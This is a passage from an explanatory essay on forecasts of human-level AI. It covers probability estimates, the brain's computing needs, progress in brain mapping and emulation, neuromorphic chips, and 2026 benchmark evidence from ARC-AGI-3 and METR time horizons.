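The last row matters for anyone who defines human-level AI by intellectual work. Removing the need for robots would, alone, raise the original estimate only to 0.7%.

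### Does multiplying many steps bias the result?

Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of uncertain steps produces a small number. The ten probabilities average about 58%, but they would have to average 79% for the overall probability to reach even 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this problem themselves and ask whether their method is a trick.

They discuss two ways it could mislead. A forecaster might forget that there may be several routes to the same result, or estimate each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by dividing the contest into six stages and giving him a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has won five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance in the sixth should be higher than 50%.

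Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided both mistakes. They kept the steps general and assumed that a world close to cheap human-level AI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than ours. They also applied the method to 2100 and got 41%, which shows that it can produce large numbers over a longer period.

This does not fully remove the bias, because success in one place can make up for failure in another. Suppose the cost of a machine depends on five independent factors with effects of similar size, each equally likely to turn out better or worse than expected. The chance that all five turn out better is 1 in 32, or about 3%, but the chance that they turn out better on balance is 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this within the cost step, where efficient software can make up for slow progress in chips. They allow for it less between steps. For example, early success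 with algorithms would leave more time for learning and less time in which a war could interrupt the work. They acknowledge that people who expect AI within five or ten years should substantially lower their estimate of the risk of disruption.

I think the method exaggerates how unlikely the event is, but that the event would be hard to achieve. Someone who rejects the 0.4% figure still has to explain how, within twenty years, the world would get enough robots, chips and electricity to do most of its work.

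### How much computing does a brain do?

The cost step has the lowest probability of the ten, and it depends heavily on the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second. They reach this by correcting a simpler estimate, in which 10¹⁵ synapses each fire about once a second and each firing counts as one operation:

10¹⁵ × 1,000 × 100 = 10²⁰ operations a second

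The factor of 1,000 reflects the complexity of a real nerve cell, based on the experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues. The factor of 100 reflects that a cell also computes when it does not fire, and it could fire about 100 times a second. Cotra had added a tenfold margin to the simpler estimate, and with that margin the result is 10²¹.

Joe Carlsmith's central estimate, in his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, is much lower. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, though he did not rule out far higher figures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate is near the top of his range.

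They estimate that in 2023 a dollar bought an hour of computing at about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A machine that needed 10²¹ operations a second would have cost $2.5 million an hour, and one that needed 10²⁰ would have cost $250,000. A machine that needed Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ would have cost $2.50, already well below the $25 limit.

The higher estimate may overstate the computation that intelligence requires. By that estimate, a hundred leading AI chips of 2023, each performing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would have had at most a thousandth of a human brain's computing power. Yet language models running on chips of this kind already outscored most people on standardised tests. A nerve cell also has to grow, repair itself and save energy, so some of its complexity may have little to do with thinking.

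Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that human-level AI could need anywhere from less than a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing to more than a thousand times as much. They were almost certain that if cheap human-level AI existed by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computing than a brain. Nearly two-thirds of their 16% comes from the possibility that 10¹⁶ operations a second or fewer would be enough.

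The higher figure is most relevant to whole brain emulation, which has to reproduce what the cells do rather than find an easier way to get the same answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected computing to become 10 to 100 times cheaper within about fifteen years. Even if it became 100 times cheaper, an emulation that needed 10²⁰ operations a second would cost $2,500 an hour. Electricity is a harder limit, because a machine performing 10²¹ operations a second on 2023 chips would use about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station. If their estimate is right, emulated people will not be competing for ordinary jobs by 2043, although a rich laboratory might run one.

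### The estimate after three and a half years

Some of what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 already looks dated. They described investors abandoning self-driving cars and noted that the technology had not affected taxi drivers' jobs. By 2025, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. This counts against their use of driving as a sign that the algorithms were missing, though they also said commercial success within the decade would not surprise them.

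They treated Anthropic's value of about $4 billion as evidence that informed investors did not expect transformative AGI by 2043. They reasoned that if such AI were worth $100 trillion a year, even a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of that for ten years would make the company worth $10 trillion. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in a single quarter, and that it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mainly on computing and infrastructure. Investors have clearly changed their minds about the company, though its value is still far below $10 trillion.

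Their essay also listed GPT-4's weaknesses, including planning, reflecting and learning continuously. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering and to work through long tasks. Learning continuously from experience, as an employee does, remains a weakness. Their essay also estimated that an agent making a thousand calls a second to GPT-4 could cost more than $100,000 an hour. Few agents make calls that often, but companies now use agents routinely, which they could not afford to do at anything near that price.

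These developments mainly affect the first three steps. If, for illustration, we raise the probability of finding the algorithms to 0.9, of fast learning to 0.8 and of low running costs to 0.5, the overall probability rises to 3.7%, even with no change in the outlook for robots or chip factories. The disasters in the last three steps have not stopped AI so far. If their risk is spread evenly over time, getting through the first three and a half years raises the chance of avoiding all three from about 60% to 66%.

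The essay's low probability estimate has therefore held up better than its reasons for doubting the software. The remaining argument is mostly a forecast about physical production and politics, which provides little evidence about whether a machine can think as well as a person.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a more sweeping argument. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could solve large cases.

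Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw perfect examples of situations and of how people behave in them. The engineer must find a program, below a certain length, that behaves acceptably in new situations slightly more often than random guessing would. They show that a method able to do this efficiently in every case would also solve another problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. They conclude that any AI systems people build in the near future can only be "decoys", which look human-like but are not.

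The proof relies on a widely held but unproven belief about which problems computers can solve efficiently. Its more important assumption is about how the situations and behaviour in the examples are distributed. In a 2024 reply, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argued that this assumption is unjustified. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for how any particular learning system learns some patterns more easily than others.

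Similarly, no locksmith can quickly open every possible lock, but opening the locks in one town may be easy if most of them are similar. Human behaviour likewise has a great deal of structure, and children learn it from limited experience. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution has prepared children to learn it, which would bring us back to Bentley's argument. But engineers can also build useful assumptions into a machine, so this answer does not show that the problem is intractable for them.

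Even if the proof held, it would apply to machines that learn from examples of what people do. It would not directly rule out a machine that copied the brain's mechanisms, since its design would start from anatomy instead of behaviour. The proof is therefore more relevant to whether language models will reach human level within twenty years than to whether brain-inspired AI will.

### Copying only what matters

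Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, argues that the brain's complexity is a much smaller obstacle than Allen thought. In a 2020 essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes distinguished the brain's learning methods from what it learns with them. An adult's brain contains a vast amount of knowledge about faces, kitchens and grammar. To understand the brain completely, neuroscientists would have to explain how it stores all this knowledge, but engineers would need only the method that acquired it.

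Developers already build ordinary neural networks this way, by writing a fairly short training program that produces billions of weights nobody can read. Byrnes thinks much of the brain, including the cortex, learns in a similar way from a nearly blank start, while older parts supply drives such as hunger and curiosity. An engineer could also ignore much of the biology, such as how cells stay alive.

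This fits Kurzweil's point about the genome, since a short genome can specify a learning method more easily than what an adult knows. It also answers Allen and Greaves's strongest argument, because much of the variation they describe may result from learning. But researchers still have to find the method and work out which details matter without already understanding the whole. That could take much less than twenty years, or much more.

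Byrnes has kept this view as language models have improved. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argued that a more brain-like kind of AI would eventually overtake them, and that very little further research might separate a version that seemed unimpressive from one far above human level. If so, we could infer little from slow progress in brain-inspired AI today about how close it is to succeeding.

Richard Loosemore, another of Kruel's respondents, went further, believing that a thinking system has so many interacting parts that it would be almost impossible to build one that was safe and worked properly unless its design stayed as close as possible to human cognition. He still gave a 90% chance that AI would be roughly as good as people at science and programming by 2025.

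Loosemore's view would still make pessimism about understanding the brain much more important. If only brain-like designs can work, and Allen is right that we are far from understanding the brain, then human-level AI of any kind is far away. If other designs can work, slow progress in neuroscience does not show that human-level AI is far away.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, gave the best-known reason to think other designs can work. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers tried to build in what they knew about how people think, which helped at first, but general methods that used more and more computing power eventually did better. The lesson was bitter because it made much careful work on human thinking seem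 unnecessary.

Sutton agrees with the pessimists that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He concludes that researchers should stop trying to build those contents into machines and instead build machines that can discover such things on their own. On this view, the brain's complexity is a reason to avoid copying it in detail, not a reason to expect slow progress.

The pattern has exceptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that in 2023 the best walking robots still relied on explicit rules from control theory, and robots that used neural networks did worse. More computing also helps less where experience is slow or expensive to collect. The lesson doesn't guarantee that language models will reach human level, either. Sutton himself has doubted that they will, because they learn from what people have written and not from the results of their own actions.

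Still, the most general AI systems of 2026 came from training large networks on large amounts of data, without a detailed theory of the brain. Aeroplanes reached the speed of birds long before anyone could build a convincing mechanical sparrow. Potter's butler may well take a century, and emulating a brain may take longer, but in the meantime a machine with a quite different design could learn to do nearly all human intellectual work.

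## How far brain-based research has got

In 1986 biologists published a wiring map of a tiny worm's nervous system, which has 302 neurons. By 2024 researchers had a comparable map of a fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Much of the recent progress towards whole brain emulation has come from maps like these and from very large computer simulations. Work on brain-like chips and learning methods has been largely separate.

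### What an emulation has to reproduce

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most recent full review of the field, distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation of a brain only has to produce the same outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal processes. The review's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but when asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

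To build an emulation, researchers need to know how the neurons are wired, how each one responds, and how the connections change as the animal learns. They get the wiring by slicing dead tissue thinly and photographing it under an electron microscope. They learn how neurons respond mainly by recording living ones, which is harder. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, and the methods that cover the most neurons are usually too slow to detect individual pulses.

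Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues made the fly map from another team's photographs of slices of a single female fly's brain (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024). Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and fly researchers, trained proofreaders and volunteers corrected its mistakes. The map contains 54.5 million synapses.

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came fairly close to supplying both. They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched film clips, then cut the same piece of its brain into almost 28,000 slices. People supervised the cutting around the clock for twelve days, and five electron microscopes then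 took about six months to photograph the slices. The tissue contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, though people have proofread the reconstructions of only some of the neurons.

The review gives roughly this picture of the field in late 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten worms | About half |
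| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Small samples, in patients |

### Why a wiring map is not a working model

Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for forty years, yet their models still reproduce only some of its simpler behaviour. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the wiring alone doesn't show how strong each synapse is or how each neuron responds. Two synapses can look alike under an electron microscope but differ in strength, which depends on which proteins they contain and how those proteins are arranged. A neuron's response also depends on the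 pores in its membrane and on chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and vary with the animal's state.

Researchers can try to work out these properties from recordings, but many combinations of them fit the same recording. For example, a weak synapse on an excitable neuron might produce the same pulses as a strong synapse on a sluggish one. The difference would matter only when something changed, such as the animal learning something or taking a drug.

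Kording and colleagues propose training a machine-learning system to predict how a synapse behaves from a detailed picture of its molecules. They compare this to AlphaFold, which learned from a large collection of known protein structures. Nobody has such a collection for synapses. To make one, laboratories would need to measure how pieces of living tissue respond to controlled interventions, then photograph the same pieces with their molecules labelled, for hundreds of kinds of synapse. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, and concede that if the method fails there, the whole programme fails.

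A map also describes one individual. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, which compares the fly map with an earlier partial one, found that strong connections were mostly the same in both animals, but their exact strength varied surprisingly, even within one fly. Such differences may not matter much for a model of a typical fly, but they matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to copy a particular person, whose memories probably lie partly in them. Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation research, helps run a competition with an eventual $100,000 prize for the first person to read a non-trivial memory from a preserved brain.

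Wiring alone has proved more useful than this might suggest. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, although its neurons are very simple. But its connections never change, so unlike real flies it can't learn or remember anything. By the review's distinction, it is still closer to a simulation of some fly behaviour than to an emulation of a fly.

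### Simulations the size of a human brain

Computers can already run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of a Chinese supercomputer. The estimates of the brain's computing power discussed earlier use ten times as many synapses, but 100 trillion is within the range that neuroscientists commonly give. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, a European group (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

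The number of neurons is a poor measure of how closely such a network resembles a brain. Feng and colleagues had no wiring map, so they used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each of about 20,000 small regions contains and how strongly the regions connect to one another. They then assigned the individual connections at random. They also kept the synapses fixed because they thought biologists knew too little about how synapses change across the whole brain. The network can imitate the difference between normal and epileptic activity, which may be useful in medicine, but it has no knowledge or skills.

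Simulating neurons more realistically takes far more computing. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of a whole mouse cortex that ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer in 2025. The model simulates the electrical currents through the branches of each neuron. It has almost ten million neurons, several thousand times fewer than the Chinese model.

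These projects suggest that computing power isn't the main limit on emulation today. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the review, names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. This partly undercuts the earlier pessimism about the computing needed to run a brain, but the simulations can't show how much a faithful copy would need, since nobody yet knows which biological details it could leave out.

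### The cost of a larger map

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse, or more than 600,000 times as many as a fly. Between the worm map of 1986 and the fly map of 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete map grew about 460-fold. At that average rate, a mouse map would arrive in the early 2060s and a human one after 2100. These dates are probably too late, because most of the growth came near the end of the period. In 2020, the largest map of part of a fly's brain had only about 20,000 complete neurons.

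Cost may be a better guide to progress. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish maps cost about $100 per neuron. The summary of their review shows the cost per neuron falling towards $1 by 2030, and gives budgets of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human one.

| Cost per neuron | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
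|---|---|---|
| $100 (recent zebrafish maps) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $14 | $1 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $1 (projection for 2030) | $70 million | $86 billion |

The projection is ambitious. The cost halved about every five years between the worm and the zebrafish, and it would have to halve about every nine months to reach $1 by 2030. Neurons in mammals are also larger and more complicated than those in a fish larva, so each one should cost more to trace. Storage is another expense, since a mouse map would take up about a million terabytes before compression, and a human map at least 2,000 times as much.

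### Is AI speeding up brain research?

AI has already sharply cut the cost of one stage of brain mapping. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing. Human correction was therefore at least 95% of the total. Since then, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, new AI methods have cut the most important error rates by a factor of ten or more, and correction now costs about as much as imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome Trust's total would fall from at least $7 billion to about half a billion.

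AI also lets researchers try experiments on a computer first. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network that learned from the recorded activity of mouse neurons. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used this network as a stand-in for the mouse that Bae and colleagues had mapped, after checking the approach against recordings from three other mice. A model can predict a neuron's response without working the way the neuron does. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether such predictions help anyone understand the brain.

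The stages that AI has not transformed are mostly physical. At the speed of Bae and colleagues' five microscopes, imaging a whole mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres would take about 220 years. The Wellcome Trust's plan called for twenty microscopes running for five years, so each would have to work about eleven times faster. This is another case of the bottleneck argument, because the microscopes limit the speed of the work even when AI does the tracing. A newer method swells the tissue so that light microscopes can make out its synapses. It may remove part of the bottleneck, and it would also show some molecules that electron microscopes miss. Recording living brains is harder to speed up, because light scatters in tissue and too much of it damages the cells. The amount of data from electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years.

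People who work on brain emulation don't expect to emulate a human brain soon. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gave three to eight years for complete emulations of a fly and a zebrafish larva, but "a few decades" for a person. The institute's co-founder, Paul Allen, had argued that complexity would slow brain research. On the institute's forecast, a human emulation within twenty years is possible but unlikely, since a mouse would presumably have to come first and nobody has emulated even the worm. A plan at Stanford is quicker but would probably produce a less faithful copy. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Such a model could help doctors even if it contained nothing like the brain's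 real wiring.

### Markram's forecast

In July 2009 Henry Markram told an audience in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain in a computer. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) quotes him as saying, "We can do it within 10 years". At the time, the largest nervous system anyone had completely mapped was a worm's.

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, first published in *Nature* as the project was ending in 2023, recounts what followed. The project received €607 million of the €1 billion it had expected. In 2014 its leaders cut most of its research on cognition, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The project's board took control away from Markram and the other two executives in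 2015.

The project never simulated a whole human brain. It produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions and a detailed model, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, of part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. It also supported a trial with 356 patients in 11 French hospitals to test whether personalised brain models could help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. One member, Yves Frégnac, complained of seeing only "bits of the brain". An independent panel reached a strongly positive conclusion, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, though EBRAINS grew out of the project. Both judgements could be right, since a project can do valuable science and still fall far short of its stated goal.

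Markram's failure is good evidence against trusting predicted dates from people raising money for brain simulation. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that the project would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". The failure is weaker evidence about the next twenty years, because Markram's team had neither a whole-brain wiring map of a fly nor today's tracing software.

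### Chips that compute with pulses

An artificial neuron in a neuromorphic chip keeps a running total, much like the voltage in a real neuron. At each moment, some of the total leaks away and incoming pulses add to what is left:

new total = (leak factor × old total) + sum of the weights of incoming pulses

If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and the total resets to zero. Suppose the threshold is 1, the leak factor is 0.9, and a pulse with a weight of 0.4 arrives at every step. The total goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, so the neuron fires on the third step. If the weight were 0.05, the total would never pass 0.5 and the neuron would never fire. The fly model and the large Chinese simulation use much the same kind of neuron.

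This can save energy because silent neurons require almost no computation. If 5% of the neurons fire at a given moment, the chip can ignore the connections from the other 95%. The chip also stores the weights next to the neurons that use them, whereas an ordinary chip uses much of its energy moving numbers between memory and processor.

The US government's Sandia National Laboratories received Intel's Hala Point system in 2024. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses in a box about the size of a microwave oven, and draws at most 2,600 watts. The Chinese system Darwin Monkey is larger. According to Sify, it has 960 chips of about 2.35 million neurons each, or roughly 2.3 billion in all, and runs on about 2,000 watts. Matching the 100 trillion synapses of the simulated human brain would take about 780 Hala Points and 2 megawatts, roughly 100,000 times the power of a real brain.

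Intel reports that systems built from Hala Point's chips can do some AI and optimisation tasks with a hundredth of the energy of conventional processors, and up to 50 times faster. The saving depends heavily on the task. eeNews Europe's *Intel breaks a billion neurons for world's largest neuromorphic computing system* explains that Hala Point's headline efficiency assumes a network with few connections and neurons that act only when something happens. Most language models are much denser. Companies also run them efficiently on ordinary chips by processing many users' requests together, and comparisons based on single inputs leave out this advantage.

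A few groups have built language models from pulse-based neurons. SpikeGPT (2023), from Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues, had 216 million weights and performed about as well as ordinary models of similar size. The team calculated that it would need about a twentieth as many operations on a suitable chip. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. They converted an ordinary open model and trained it further, and the result came close to comparable ordinary models on standard tests. With an input of 4 million tokens (words or parts of words), it started answering more than 100 times faster.

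SpikingBrain's speed came mostly from a method of handling long texts with less computation, which ordinary networks can also use. It ran on conventional graphics chips, so its energy savings were estimates of what a pulse-based chip might achieve. Because it got much of its knowledge from an ordinary model, it shows that pulses can reproduce abilities engineers already know how to create, perhaps at lower cost. Cheaper computing would help AI meet a definition of human-level AI that includes cost, but these systems give little reason to expect pulses to add abilities that other networks lack.

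### Learning methods borrowed from the brain

Some ideas from neuroscience have strongly influenced AI. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to small parts of what it sees, such as an edge at a particular angle. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this principle in 1980, and later networks based on his design dominated image recognition. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing program learned partly by replaying stored experiences, as the hippocampus appears to do during rest. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, came from work on machine translation and draws much less on neuroscience.

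Researchers now look to the brain mainly for help with continual learning. A network that learns a new task tends to overwrite the weights it needed for an old one. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind borrowed the idea that the brain makes important synapses harder to change. Their network learns a second task by minimising

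error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the first task, Fᵢ is how much the first task depends on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. For a given change in a weight, the penalty is proportional to Fᵢ. With this method, one network learned ten Atari games in turn, though less well than ten separate networks would have. In 2025 Google researchers tried another idea from the brain in a network called Hope, whose parts learn at different speeds. It did better than ordinary designs in tests with fairly small language models.

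The brain deserves less credit for progress in learning from few examples, though it may have inspired a useful experiment. In 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence published a network with only 27 million weights, in which a slow module guides a fast one, loosely modelled on how the brain seems to combine slow planning with quick computation. After training on about 1,000 examples, it solved 40% of a set of visual puzzles that were difficult for much larger language models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the puzzles, measured 32% on a hidden set. It also found that an ordinary network of the same size did almost as well when it too could revise its answer repeatedly, so the part that worked was not especially brain-like. A researcher at Samsung then dropped the biological reasoning and scored 45% with a network of 7 million weights.

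Investors have since removed much of the shortage of money that Steve Potter described in 2015. In December 2025 Unconventional AI raised $475 million to build computers that approach the brain's energy efficiency, more than the European Union paid towards the Human Brain Project over ten years. A month later Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to develop AI that learns from far less data, as people do.

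The pace of brain mapping and recording supports the view that whole brain emulation is more than twenty years from reaching human level. That pace has little bearing on learning methods borrowed from the brain, which don't depend on better microscopes. A good method could spread through the industry within months, and engineers would probably add it to the large networks they already have. The first human-level AI might then be a language model that learns continually by a method taken from the brain, and people would disagree about whether to call it brain-inspired.

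## Whether AI has reached human level, and how the forecasts have fared

In September 2026, two executives with a large stake in the answer said that human-level AI had arrived or nearly arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

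Neither of them named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with one another. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the chief executive Sam Altman had said about a week earlier that the company was not quite there, and its chief research officer put progress at 80%. The term once had legal force, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft ended Microsoft's rights to later technology if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with fixed dates.

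OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and institutions, so the threshold changes when they do. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales is confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

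The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with the tests proposed since Alan Turing's. It found none that was generally accepted, and several had never been run on Astra. OpenAI reported widely varying scores for Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society declined to credit Astra with a mathematical proof that a different OpenAI model had produced, because abilities spread across several systems do not make any one of them general.

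### A game without instructions

Brockman's main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple, turn-based computer games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it in few moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, designed it to measure how efficiently a system learns something new.

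Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, which is roughly how long the model thinks before it moves:

| Reasoning effort | ARC Prize's standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
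| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The difference is mostly due to memory. OpenAI had already investigated the standard set-up because an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

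The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only partly right. Better memory also helped Sol, but Sol still scored far below Astra, so much of the improvement came from the model. The higher figure also seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize reports both figures, and thinks a future AGI should be able to work with only the notes it chooses to keep.

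Before launching the test, ARC Prize expected that machines might solve the games but need many more moves than people. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, a version of Google's Gemini 4 at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Several cheaper models released that autumn scored under 10%.

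ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life.

### How long a task can AI finish?

The time horizon has become the most widely quoted measure of AI progress, perhaps because it comes in hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. One way to write the curve is

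chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year, compared with doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

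A worker who fails half the time is not much use unless somebody checks the results, so the horizon at 80% success matters more for many jobs. It is a good deal shorter:

| Model | 50% success | 80% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 10 |

The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Huxiu gives the other pair and attributes it to GPT-6, but 12 hours was METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. If the same ratios held for the best models of November 2026, their 27 hours would fall to between two and a half and five hours. At the current pace, reliable performance would then be about nine to twelve months behind the headline number.

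Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a time horizon of about half a minute, but this is only an extrapolation, because nobody can measure a 99% horizon well. METR (2026) estimated that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

The figures for long tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) disclosed in January 2026 that its older set had 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

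However, the same proportional increase in task length may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that growth in task length overstates some of the earlier progress and, if anything, understates recent progress.

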